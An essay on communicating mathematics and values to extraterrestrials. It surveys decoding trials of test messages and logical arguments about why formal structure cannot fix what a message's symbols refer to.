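Because a radio message reaches only those who can receive it, the astronomer Jill Tarter defined intelligence, for the purposes of the search, as the ability to build a transmitter. At the 1971 conference, Lev Gindilis compared sender and receiver to players in a cooperative game who cannot confer. Both must account for the same physical facts, since interstellar gas and planetary atmospheres affect some wavelengths more than others. It is also hard to see how anyone could design a radio telescope without geometry.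 Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, concludes that we need to prepare only for aliens similar enough to us to build radio or laser transmitters.

Kukla replies that organisms could evolve to sense and emit radio waves without knowing any physics. The blogger answers that this is plausible over short distances but much less so between stars. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner question whether technologically advanced aliens need to do science at all. People brewed beer and made steel for centuries before they could explain either process. A radio telescope would be much harder to develop by trial and error, though, and I know of no human technology of comparable precision that people developed without measurement and calculation.

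The argument also makes success more likely only by limiting the audience to minds that have had to build a transmitter. It gives no reason to expect other minds to share our mathematics.

### Different questions and different concepts

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepts that there is one nature with one set of laws, but denies that this leads to one science. He treats science as an interaction between nature and inquirers, whose bodies, senses and societies affect the result. Inquirers who ask the same question get the same answer, but different creatures may ask different questions. He imagines jellyfish-like beings in a soupy sea with few solid objects. They might compare amounts without ever using numbers, and their geometry might deal with how things connect instead of with sizes and shapes. The example directly challenges Minsky, because counting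 is less useful where there are few separate things to count. It is weaker against the radio argument, since these beings would need numbers to tune a receiver.

Vakoch (2015), in *Communicating with the other*, asks whether another civilisation's mathematics and science might explain the universe well without mapping directly onto ours. Philosophers of science call theories incommensurable when they lack a common standard or vocabulary for comparison, an idea that Thomas Kuhn made famous in 1962. Lemarchand distinguishes a failure of method, where the two sides have no shared way of testing claims, from a failure of meaning, where they use the same term for different concepts. The usual example of a failure of meaning is "mass", which means different things in Newton's physics and Einstein's. Physicists still learn both theories and work out when Newton's is accurate enough, but they do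 so with textbooks, teachers and experiments, which the receiver of a one-way message does not have.

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez reject as a "romance" the belief that any highly intelligent being would share our mathematics. They argue that people build mathematical ideas from bodily experience through conceptual metaphors, which let them reason about one kind of thing as if it were another. For example, people treat numbers as points on a line, or treat an endless process as a finished thing and call it infinity. The magazine *American Scientist* (2001) judged that the book succeeds to a considerable extent in describing human concepts, but that serious mathematical errors mar it.

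Someone who pictures numbers as points and someone who defines them as sets agree that 2 + 2 = 4, so these examples do not show that aliens would get different sums. But the two may extend arithmetic differently and find different lessons obvious. That matters for Lincos, which introduces infinite decimals early. A receiver might accept that the binary digits of one third never end but resist treating them as a completed number. Vakoch worries that confusion about infinity could make later lessons unintelligible, and he proposes using three-dimensional space and motion as the foundation for discussing human behaviour instead.

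### Human mathematicians who disagree about logic

Intuitionism, the school founded by Freudenthal's mentor Brouwer, shows that even people with the same brains and education can disagree about logic. Most mathematicians accept the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. Suppose nobody has found a hundred sevens in a row in the digits of pi or proved that there are none. A classical mathematician says that such a run either exists or does not. An intuitionist will not assert this until someone has a method for settling the question. Intuitionists also reject the general practice of proving a statement by deriving a contradiction from its denial.

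The disagreement goes beyond caution about proofs, because each side has theorems that the other rejects. As Shells and Pebbles explains, every function defined on all the real numbers is continuous in intuitionistic mathematics. Classical mathematics allows functions that jump, such as one that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others.

An intuitionist accepts "7 is even or 7 is not even" as readily as a classical mathematician does, because anyone can check whether 7 is even. A sender could therefore transmit thousands of such lines without revealing which meaning of "or" it had in mind. The difference would appear only later, when the sender relied on excluded middle for something nobody could check. But the same agreement supports Minsky's view of elementary arithmetic, since the two sides don't disagree about any particular sum.

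Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, argues from Gödel's theorem that alien mathematics must partly differ from ours. The theorem shows that any consistent system with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, but it does not imply that two civilisations would choose different systems. Freitas also thought it unlikely that humans and aliens would have nothing in common.

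### Number in honeybees

Honeybees offer a rare chance to test a mind unlike ours, since their ancestors separated from ours more than half a billion years ago. Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, trained 14 bees in a Y-shaped maze. At the entrance each bee saw a set of shapes. If the shapes were blue, it had to fly to the arm showing one more shape, and if they were yellow, to the arm showing one fewer. The bees got sugar water for correct choices and a bitter solution for wrong ones. After 100 trials, they chose correctly about two-thirds of the time in tests without rewards, where guessing would have given half. In an earlier experiment the same group trained bees to pick the smaller of two numbers, and those bees tended to treat an empty card as smaller than one.

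The bees may not have used number at all. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, found that bees trained on a typical task of this kind had learned other visual cues that varied with the number of shapes. A simple computer model with no concept of number could also learn the task.

If the bees did use number, the experiments suggest that a very different brain can handle small quantities, which fits Minsky's argument. But bees and humans evolved on the same planet, among the same countable flowers and predators, so the bees are weak evidence about minds in Rescher's soupy sea. The experiments also don't show that bees would develop arithmetic on their own, because the experimenters chose the task. The bees did learn to connect an arbitrary signal, blue, with adding one, but this took a hundred rounds in which correct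 choices brought sugar and wrong ones a bitter taste. A one-way message cannot reward its receiver for a correct guess.

### Recognising the mathematics in a message

A receiver with mathematics equivalent to ours might still not notice it in a signal. The Arecibo message has 1,679 bits because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, which its designers hoped would prompt the receiver to arrange the bits in a rectangle. Whyte argues that even a civilisation with its own concept of "prime number" might miss the hint. Mathematicians had to settle cases that early definitions left open. Euclid's definition does not say whether 1 is prime, and the modern definition, which excludes it, became universal only in the early twentieth century. Freitas's example of a message of primes begins 1, 3, 5, 7, which includes 1 and omits 2.

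Whyte imagines a planet whose mathematicians first studied twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, and used the word "prime" only for these. There, 73 counts as prime because 71 is its twin, but 23 does not, so 1,679, which is 23 times 73, looks unremarkable. On another imaginary planet, the word covers so many kinds of number that prime factors attract no attention.

These stories show that recognition could fail, but the message depends less on the concept of a prime than they suggest. A receiver who wants to try rectangles can divide 1,679 by every number from 2 to 40, and only 23 goes in exactly. The greater risk is that the receiver never thinks of a rectangle. Freitas points out that aliens whose screens scan in a spiral might send 1,429 bits, a prime number, and that humans might never guess how to lay them out.

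The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubts that any mathematical pattern could prove that a signal came from an intelligent sender. He argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many simple systems can generate primes, and that turbulent gas around a star may quickly perform more computation than all of human intellectual history. Minsky's result adds to this doubt, because if the simplest machines already count, counting is weak evidence of a mind. Astronomers know of no natural source that transmits the primes, so such a signal would still deserve attention. But a cautious receiver could recognise every number in it and look for a physical cause instead of a meaning.

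### From numbers to goals

Even a receiver who recognises both the mathematics and the sender's intelligence may understand only the numbers. Vakoch (2014) introduces a chapter on this by the anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley in *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, a volume he edited for NASA. Enthusiasts often compare an alien message to the Greek texts that medieval Europe recovered from Islamic scholars. Finney and Bentley add the less encouraging cases of Egyptian and Maya writing. Scholars deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which repeats its text in Greek, a language they could already read.

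The Maya case shows that even human readers can understand a text's numbers without being able to decipher the rest from them. By the end of the nineteenth century, scholars could read Maya numerals and work out the calendar, but they could not read most of the other signs. Some experts even came to believe that the inscriptions dealt with little besides time and the stars. Progress came after 1952, when the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov argued that many signs stood for syllables, and it depended on Mayan languages that people still speak. In the same volume, the semiotician Richard Saint-Gelais calls the challenge of alien messages "metasemiotic", meaning that receivers have to work out what kind of sign they are looking at before they can ask what it means.

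Minsky thought that humans and aliens could understand each other because they would share ways of thinking. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of them, so a mind that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. To control its surroundings, a mind also needs to identify causes, which are features that help it predict the effects of its actions. To solve hard problems, it needs goals and a sense of progress towards them. Minsky based this last point on the General Problem Solver, a theory that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, in which a problem-solver replaces each difficult problem with easier ones. He admitted that he could not prove every intelligence must work this way, but he knew of no alternative as powerful.

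The evidence that another mind would share our ideas of objects, causes and goals is much thinner than the evidence for counting. Minsky suspected that these ideas were as isolated as arithmetic, but he did not find them by searching through small machines. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, because they can vary in many ways.

Even if he was right about goals, sparseness gives no reason for two minds to have the same goals, though it might explain why both have the concept. A problem-solver of this kind compares its present situation with a desired one and looks for actions that reduce the difference, whatever the desired situation is. One solver could use this procedure to keep a river full and another to drain the same river, and each could understand exactly what the other was doing. Limited resources might lead both to save time and materials, which would give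 them something to trade, but each would use what it saved for its own project.

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram proposes that the weather performs computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain, yet he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes to it. A receiver that does have purposes is much easier to address. It might learn from a message that the sender's goal is to protect whatever can suffer, provided it could also work out what "suffer" refers to. Minsky argued that we could converse with aliens "provided they are motivated to cooperate". His arguments about shared concepts do not establish whether they would adopt the sender's goal as their own.

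## How well test messages have been decoded

Only humans and the programs they write can test a message meant for aliens. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* acknowledges that testing on humans sounds paradoxical when the aim is to avoid human assumptions, but no other known species builds radio telescopes. A reader has to find the layout of the symbols, work out the notation, identify the things it describes, and understand why the sender is describing them. The few trials so far have tested some of these steps much better than others.

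### Pictures in strings of bits

After a 1961 conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, the astronomer Frank Drake sent the other participants a string of 551 zeros and ones and asked what it meant. Like the later Arecibo message, the bits form a picture when laid out in the right grid, here 19 by 29. The picture includes a human, the solar system, and atoms of carbon and oxygen. Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, recounts that Drake wrote to nine people and received one answer. The engineer Bernard Oliver replied with his own string of bits, which formed a martini glass with an olive in it. Oliver had found the layout but, according to BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*, failed to interpret even the simple numbering scheme. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had seen the puzzle in a magazine for amateur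 codebreakers sent Drake a correct solution.

Oliver also composed a longer message of 1,271 bits, or 31 times 41. Some accounts, such as daviddarling.info, confuse it with Drake's and so credit Oliver with decoding his own picture. The cryptologist Lambros Callimahos published a reading of it but no trial results. His *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* explains that the bits belong in 31 rows of 41 because that looks less random than 41 rows of 31. The picture shows two figures beside a column of eight planets. One figure points to the fourth planet, so Callimahos concludes that the aliens live there. He takes a wavy line beside the third planet to mean water, and a fish to mean that the aliens have visited Earth and must have space travel. But the fish could equally mean that they had only guessed what lives in water, and even the conclusion about where they live assumes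 that an outstretched arm means "this one".

In April 2016, the astrophysicist René Heller tested a message on a much larger audience by posting 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook. The bits form seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first three pages show a frame, the numbers from 0 to 756 and the first 757 primes. The other four each show a picture below two large numbers that give a length and a time. The pictures are of a sine wave, an alien, a telescope, and four planets or moons.

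Readers could work out the units from the sine-wave page. The length number on that page represented the signal's wavelength, 66.3 centimetres, and the time number represented its supposed travel time, 50 years. On the alien's page, the length number was about 3.7 times as large and the time number 3.6 times as large, so the alien was 2.45 metres tall and its lifespan was 180 years.

The first solutions arrived the next day. In just over five weeks, Heller received 66 correct entries from 71 people, and the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) mentions about 30 others whose answers were not fully correct. Roughly half of the correct entries were independent, and the rest drew on public discussion, including a solution someone had posted online. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many people tried and gave up.

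Heller also helped his readers more than an alien sender could. He offered three hints, including that the message was an image, and asked six questions, such as "What is the typical body height of our interstellar counterparts?" Anyone who read that question knew that one of the numbers was a height. Heller acknowledges that nobody has shown whether readers would interpret the numbers correctly without such questions. Many readers took the time on the sine-wave page to be the wave's period, which is at least as natural as the meaning he intended.

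### A message without pictures

In *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009), planetary scientist Michael Busch and physicist Rachel Reddick tested a message made only of symbols, in the tradition of Lincos. Busch wrote about 75 kilobits, and Reddick tried to read them, mostly with pencil and paper. Busch removed 10 to 20 per cent from the beginning to imitate a telescope picking up a signal partway through. He told Reddick only that the message did not use the picture format of earlier transmissions.

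Reddick noticed that two strings were far more common than the rest and about equally frequent. They often appeared side by side in one order but never in the other, as closing and opening brackets do when one statement follows another. She found bracketed lines with the same number on both sides of a sign. Like the RIK in Freudenthal's lessons, that sign could have meant "is at most", but she correctly read it as "equals". She went on to decode arithmetic, powers and the constants e and π. A reader who already knows the mathematics can correct some of the sender's mistakes. The printed message gives e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828, but Reddick still recognised it, perhaps because another line correctly gives its square as 7.38906.

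Reddick found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Busch made this step with numbers that are the same in any system of units, such as 1,836.15, the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's. From there he built up units, particles, atoms, the Sun and its planets, and finally Earth's oxygen-rich atmosphere. Reddick decoded all of this accurately in about twelve hours. This is the best result so far for a purely symbolic message, and it shows that a reader can get from numbers to physical things using one. But she was a single reader with a scientific education much like the sender's. She sped up the chemistry by recognising the formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water, and she already knew what the Sun is made of.

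Five undergraduates also tried the message, for no more than an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of them also worked out the integers and the signs for "equals" and "does not equal". By contrast, Reddick called one of the pictorial Cosmic Call messages trivial to decipher, because she only had to adjust the width of a window on her screen. That gave her the layout of the pictures, which a reader still has to interpret.

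### A Sign in Space

The artist Daniela de Paulis and her colleagues gave their readers much less help. In May 2023, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message they designed for the art project A Sign in Space. Radio observatories on Earth recorded it and released the raw data. According to ESA, a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract an image of white dots on a black background, which they called the "starmap".

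It took about another year to work out what the dots encoded. Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli treated the starmap as one stage of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule. The SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, published their method. Following instructions in the message's header, the Chaffins divided the grid into two-by-two blocks and rotated every block that held exactly one dot. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots formed diagrams of five amino acids. The diagrams lasted one step, about a tenth of a second in their simulation. The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* explains that clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 pixels stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, after their atomic numbers.

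The Chaffins sent their solution in June 2024, and the designers confirmed that the amino acids were what they had encoded. However, Nicioli reports in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* that the volunteers had not agreed on what the amino acids meant. The rule works equally well in both directions, so the message could show amino acids breaking up and scattering through space, or scattered atoms coming together to form these building blocks of life. Keli Chaffin suggested that the message might just mean "Hello!"

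The message may have had no single meaning to find, so the disagreement does not prove that the readers missed something. De Paulis wanted people to produce many interpretations and told ESA that she was "not interested in the solution".

### Programs that look for structure

A program can find the layout of some messages without recognising anything in them. Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, assume only that the message is orderly and that the sender is not trying to deceive. For a picture, the method works like this:

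1. Arrange the bits in rows of every plausible length.
2. Divide each arrangement into small squares.
3. Look up each square in a catalogue of what very short computer programs produce. A square that many programs produce counts as simple.
4. Combine the scores and look for row lengths where the whole arrangement is unusually simple.

For the Arecibo message, the complexity drops sharply at the correct width of 23. In a test on six images, the correct width was always among the three best candidates and came first for four of the images. Small pictures are vulnerable to noise, and the method fails to find the Arecibo message's width once more than about 1.5 per cent of the bits are wrong. It can tolerate errors in about 30 per cent of the bits if every pixel is enlarged to a six-by-six square, but the sender would have to do this because the receiver does not yet know where the rows end.

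Zenil and colleagues describe their result as a link between geometry and meaning, but in their method they define meaning as the arrangement the sender intended. They accept that the pictures in the Arecibo message depend almost completely on human visual conventions. Hutson (2023) points out in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* that a reader with the right layout might still take a shape for an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge. A different measure, in *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025), also identifies the Arecibo message as probably meaningful and finds its proportions, again without identifying what it shows.

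People can recover more complicated rules, too. In a 2022 online contest, players had two weeks to explain a binary file supposedly from aliens, but needed only two days. They first realised that the file held 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format. The program behind it starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, then moves along the list and adds new numbers at the end. It looks at the next two numbers, x and y. If either is greater than 2 or less than −2, it adds x/2 and moves on one place, so the fourth number is half of 1.3. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves on two places. The quick solution prompted a harder sequel, *Challenge*, whose generating program took nearly ten minutes to run. The players of the first contest could reproduce the file exactly, but its numbers did not stand for anything.

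### Language models and invented worlds

Recent tests of AI systems have mostly used invented languages and worlds instead of complete messages. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) write that nobody had tested a method for communicating with aliens, although Busch and Reddick had done so. Cordella and Cappelli created a world of 32 scenes and an "alien" vocabulary of six words. One word means "red and fast", for example, and another means "an even number". A language model described scenes in this vocabulary, and a conventional program tried to learn the words.

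The main danger was that the program would assign a word the wrong meaning without detecting the error. In one run it took the word for "red and fast" to mean "red and triangular". When the researchers planted misleading examples, simple methods that learned only from the scenes they were shown were misled by them in every run. A program that chose revealing scenes and tested its predictions detected them all, but the reader of a one-way message cannot ask for another scene. The task was also much easier than reading an alien message, because the program started with a list of 32 possible meanings that included the right one for every word.

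For two words outside that list, which had more complicated rules, Cordella and Cappelli had language models suggest meanings for the program to check. The program recovered 18 per cent of these words with suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without accepting a wrong meaning. *ExplorationBench* (2026) had leading AI systems explore "alien worlds" whose hidden rules contradict what the systems learned in training. The systems could discover such rules, but not reliably, and they did not always use the rules they found.

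### What success and failure show

Across these trials, readers found the layout more readily than the meaning, partly because a reader can check a layout against the message itself. The wrong width looks disorderly. Nothing in the starmap provides a similar check on whether life is assembling or scattering. Reddick did identify physical things, but she could compare the numbers in the message with physicists' measurements. A reader who thought a message was about kindness would have no measured constant to compare it with. None of these messages was meant to convey a value, so even the successful trials did not test whether readers could decode one.

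Human success is also weak evidence that aliens would succeed. In Scientific American's *New Keys to Help Extraterrestrials Unlock Our Messages*, Vakoch warns that a clue that looks obvious to humans may be obscure to an extraterrestrial. Ken Chaffin, for instance, recognised the amino acids from school chemistry. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* suggests having students in the United States and China exchange messages, which could expose some cultural assumptions. But the students would all be human, and they would probably share much of their science education.

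We learn more when human readers fail than when they succeed, because humans have all these advantages. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that aliens would understand a message, and that determined human readers would succeed 95 per cent of the time if aliens could understand it and 70 per cent of the time if they could not. Human success should then raise the designer's estimate for the aliens only to 58 per cent, while human failure should lower it to 14 per cent. The inputs are invented, but any figures that make human success likely in both cases will have a similar effect.

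A failure to decode a message is much weaker evidence against it if the readers barely tried. Drake's other eight correspondents may never have attempted his puzzle, and the undergraduates had only an hour. Aliens might also be cleverer than human readers, or willing to spend centuries on a message.

Success by a language model trained on human text has the same weakness as human success, because the model has learned from the writing of the senders' own species and has probably met descriptions of the Arecibo message. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, removed that advantage by training a model only on artificial sequences. When they gave it the beginning of a real text, it learned from that text to predict what came next, but they write that it "has not learned a language". A receiver with the same ability might predict the next line of Lincos without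 connecting any of its symbols to the world.

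## Why formal structure does not fix reference

Better decoding would not necessarily connect a message's symbols to the world. If a set of sentences is true under one interpretation, it is almost always true under others, and some of those replace the things the sender cares about with things the sender doesn't care about.

### Shuffling the objects

Suppose the world contains only Ann, Bob and a rock. Ann and Bob can suffer and the rock cannot. The sender transmits two sentences:

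∃x ∃y (Sx ∧ Sy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Sz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

∀x (Sx → Px)

Here ∃x means "there is an x", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The second sentence is the sender's original wish, with S for "can suffer" and P for "is under the receiver's protection". The first adds that exactly two things can suffer. Now swap Ann and the rock, and carry both predicates along:

| | Intended interpretation | After the swap |
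|---|---|---|
| S applies to | Ann and Bob | the rock and Bob |
| P applies to | Ann and Bob | the rock and Bob |
| Exactly two things are S | true | true |
| Whatever is S is P | true | true |

A receiver that acted on the second reading would guard the rock and leave Ann unprotected, even if it understood protection perfectly. If it takes S to pick out Bob and the rock, guarding those two makes both sentences true.

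The same thing works for any set of sentences, however long:

1. Take an interpretation that makes all the sentences true.
2. Give each object a stand-in from among the same objects, so that no two objects share one and every object is a stand-in for something.
3. Reinterpret the language. A name now refers to the stand-in for whatever it referred to before. A predicate applies to the stand-ins for the things it applied to before, and a relation holds between the stand-ins for the things it held between.
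4. Check the simplest sentences. "Sa" is now true if S applies to the stand-in for the object that a used to name, and by step 3 this happens in exactly the cases where "Sa" was true before. "a = b" also keeps its truth value, since different objects have different stand-ins.
5. Check sentences with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". Their truth depends only on the truth of their parts, which has not changed.
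6. Check sentences with "every" and "there is". They run through all the objects, and the stand-ins are the same objects in a different order.

Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, pictures this as moving objects around beneath their labels while the labels stay in place. The same sentences still come out true. He traces such arguments back to Gottlob Frege in 1893.

Adding sentences does not help. The sender might introduce R for "is a rock" and transmit "nothing that is R is S". After the swap, R applies to Ann and S applies to the rock, so the new sentence is still true. If the sender names Ann and transmits "Ann suffers", that sentence also stays true, because the name now refers to the rock. In a world of a thousand objects, shuffling can make S pick out any of the 499,500 possible pairs.

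A shuffle cannot change what a predicate applies to if it applies to everything or to nothing. This argument would therefore not affect a sender who wanted everything in the world protected. Most values apply to some things and not others, though, and a shuffle can change which things those are.

The theorem shows only that the sentences cannot rule out the shuffled interpretation, so ruling it out requires something besides the sentences. A reader may still find that interpretation implausible.

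### Newman, Quine and Putnam

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic character. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that knowledge of structure alone would be almost empty. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, recounts Newman's example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots for each pair of acquaintances, the dots and the people have the same structure, although knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

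Suppose the acquaintances among four people form a ring. Any four pebbles also stand in a relation with that structure. If we number the pebbles, we can define the relation as holding between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. The relation may be pointless, but it exists whenever there are four pebbles. So someone who says only that the parts of the world stand in some relation with a certain structure has told us little more than how many parts there are. Similarly, "there is some property that exactly two things have" is true of any world with at least two things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

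Votsis thinks the charge of triviality goes too far. Arithmetic can tell us what 133 plus 123 is, but someone who counts two piles of objects and gets that total still learns something about the piles. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, add that scientists state what their theories are about, such as particles, genes or markets, and whether those things have a given structure is then no longer trivial. They accept that this gives up on purely structural knowledge. It is a good defence of science, because other scientists know what a gene is, but the sender of a one-way message would first have to convey that.

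According to Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, knowing only that some relations satisfy a theory tells us little besides how many things there are. Knowing the structure of particular relations tells us a great deal about how things are arranged, but not which things they are. A receiver who had decoded a long message perfectly would have only this structural knowledge. It might know that S-things have parents, avoid certain events and live about eighty years, so long as it read "parent", "avoid" and "year" as the sender did.

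In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. Quine described how the same problem could arise between humans. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which local expression means "the same". Changing the translation of that expression can compensate for changing the translation of "gavagai", so Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers do.

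These alternatives could still matter when specifying a value, even though they seem harmless compared with swapping Ann and the rock, where the linguist isn't even looking at the right part of the field. A receiver who thought the message was about brief stages of people might see nothing wrong with replacing Ann every night with an exact duplicate.

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, presented in *Realism and Reason* in 1977, grants more than either of the others, since it starts from an ideal theory of the world that agrees with every possible observation. The shuffle still gives this theory many interpretations. So does the completeness theorem of logic, by which any consistent set of sentences in a language like the sender's has an interpretation that involves only natural numbers. Button stresses that neither result depends on sophisticated mathematics. The second is a concern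 for anyone who starts a message with arithmetic, because a receiver who has read hundreds of lines about numbers could take the lines about suffering to be about numbers too. If the sender has not contradicted itself, some such reading will fit.

Newman, Quine and Putnam made different points. Newman complained that a purely structural claim has hardly any content. Quine's linguist has plenty of evidence, including gestures and answers to questions, and still cannot settle on one translation. Quine accepted that there might be no fact about which is right. Putnam found that conclusion absurd and used it against realists who think our words must somehow correspond to a world wholly independent of our minds. Khlentzos (2025) writes in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* that such realists must explain what makes one interpretation the intended one, since fitting every observation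 and every theoretical principle is not enough.

### Why numbers are a special case

If every theory has unintended interpretations, so does arithmetic, yet readers of test messages have managed arithmetic well. One reason is that arithmetic stays the same when its objects trade places, as long as its relations are adjusted to match. Suppose a receiver swaps 3 and 5 and adjusts "plus", "greater than" and everything else accordingly. The object that used to be 5 now comes straight after 2 and has two factors, 1 and itself. It does everything that 3 did, and there is no further question of whether it is the real 3. Only the structure matters, with a first number, exactly one next number after each, no loops, and no numbers that can't be reached by counting up from the first.

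The sender still has to convey that structure, which is hard. In first-order logic, "every x" ranges over individual objects, here the numbers. Peano's axioms for arithmetic, written this way, have non-standard models, which contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "numbers" larger than all of these. We can show this by adding to the axioms a new name c and the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite number of these sentences are true together with the axioms if c is a large enough ordinary number. By the compactness theorem, a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one. So some model makes the axioms and all the new sentences true, and in that model c is larger than every ordinary number. Making every first-order truth of arithmetic an axiom would not rule out such models. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical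 realism* gives the general result that no first-order theory rich enough to contain arithmetic has models of only one structure.

Second-order logic also allows statements about every set of numbers. Induction then becomes the principle that any set containing 0, and the next number after each of its members, contains every number. The ordinary numbers form such a set, so there can be no extra number c. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all interpretations of such axioms share one structure. If we pair the zeros of two interpretations, then pair the next numbers in order, induction guarantees that every number in each has a partner in the other. Logicians call a theory with this property categorical.

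However, the receiver has to understand "every set" to mean every set. Button explains that if the receiver takes it to cover only some sets, the unintended models return. A further sentence insisting on all sets could be misread in the same way. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) examines the work of the philosopher Charles Parsons, who sees an "inescapable vagueness" here. Parsons begins with strings of strokes. We can imagine adding one more stroke to any string, and he traces our confidence in this to our experience of space and time. Freudenthal's method is similar, since it gave the receiver rows of pulses to extend before it introduced any axioms.

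In 1959, Stanley Tennenbaum found another way to exclude the extra numbers. He proved that no computer program can correctly add the elements of a non-standard model of Peano's first-order axioms, if the model is small enough for each element to have its own ordinary numeral as a label. The proof uses two lists of numbers with no members in common. A program can print each list, but no program can sort all the numbers into two groups with the first list in one group and the second list in the other. Every non-standard model contains an element that the nth prime divides if n is on the first list and does not divide if n is on the second. A program that could add in the model could test whether each prime divides this element by searching for a quotient and a remainder, and could therefore sort the numbers, which no program can do.

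If the receiver knows that a machine can carry out addition, arithmetic has only one possible structure. A sceptic could object that a receiver with a strange idea of "finite" might also misunderstand what it means for a calculation to end after finitely many steps. Programs like those in CosmicOS have an advantage here over descriptions of programs, because a receiver who builds the machine has a working example of addition.

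The sender has now conveyed everything arithmetic needs. A sender who conveyed the same amount about "suffer" would have told the receiver only that exactly two things occupy a certain position. Bob and the rock can occupy it as well as Bob and Ann can, and unlike in arithmetic, it matters which two do.

### Left, right and antimatter

In one example from physics, description leaves exactly one choice between two options unresolved. In 1964 Martin Gardner asked how we could tell a distant being which side we call left if there is no object we can both look at. He called this the Ozma problem, after Frank Drake's 1960 search for alien radio signals. Juba and Sudan note that two speakers could use "left" and "right", and "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise", with opposite meanings and still have a conversation that seemed entirely sensible to each of them.

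The physicist Richard Feynman (1957) posed the puzzle as how to tell someone which side our hearts are on. Magnets don't solve it. Physicists use a rule involving one hand to say which end of an electromagnet is north. Someone who used the other hand throughout would call that end south, but would still get the right answer when they applied the rule again to work out how a wire moves, because the two mistakes cancel. Every law physicists knew until the mid-1950s worked equally well in a mirror.

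Then Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University and her colleagues cooled radioactive cobalt in a strong magnetic field until its nuclei lined up. The nuclei emitted more electrons in one direction along the field than in the other, which a mirror-symmetric law would forbid. Feynman turned the result into instructions for someone building a model of a human:

1. Line up nuclei of cobalt-60 in a magnetic field, and place the model so that most of the electrons travel in the direction from foot to head.
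2. In the same field, send a current of electrons through a wire from the face to the back of the head.
3. The wire moves to the left, so put the heart on that side.

The receiver can carry out these steps without knowing what "left" means, because the movement of the wire shows which side is left. The receiver must already know what "head", "face", "electron" and "cobalt" mean.

However, Feynman expected that a receiver made of antimatter, whose particles have the opposite electric charge to ours, would follow the instructions and put the heart on the wrong side. He knew of no way to warn it. Wu's result relates left to the sign of electric charge, but the receiver may not know which charge we call negative. *Flavour Dynamics & CP Violation in the SM* compares this to explaining that the thumb is on the left of the right hand, which is correct but circular.

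A discovery in 1964 removed this circularity. The long-lived neutral kaon, an unstable particle, sometimes decays into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and sometimes into an electron, together with other particles. *Flavor physics and CP violation* (2019) gives the difference between the two rates as about 0.33% of their total, or roughly 1,003 positrons for every 997 electrons. Positrons are also the more common product in a laboratory made of antimatter. The sender can therefore explain that our atoms contain whichever of the two particles these decays produce less often. A receiver whose atoms contain the other one knows to reverse Feynman's instructions. *Kaon and Charm Physics* therefore treats the decay as an absolute definition of positive charge and, together with an experiment like Wu's, of left and right.

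A one-way message can convey left and right by describing an experiment for the receiver to run. The result distinguishes the two directions, which the symbols alone could not do. Nobody knows of an experiment that distinguishes everything that can suffer from everything that cannot. A sender could describe nerve cells, or how injured animals behave, and ask the receiver to protect whatever has those cells or behaves that way. The sender would then have to hope that suffering always accompanies those features and never occurs without them.

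### Causes and natural properties

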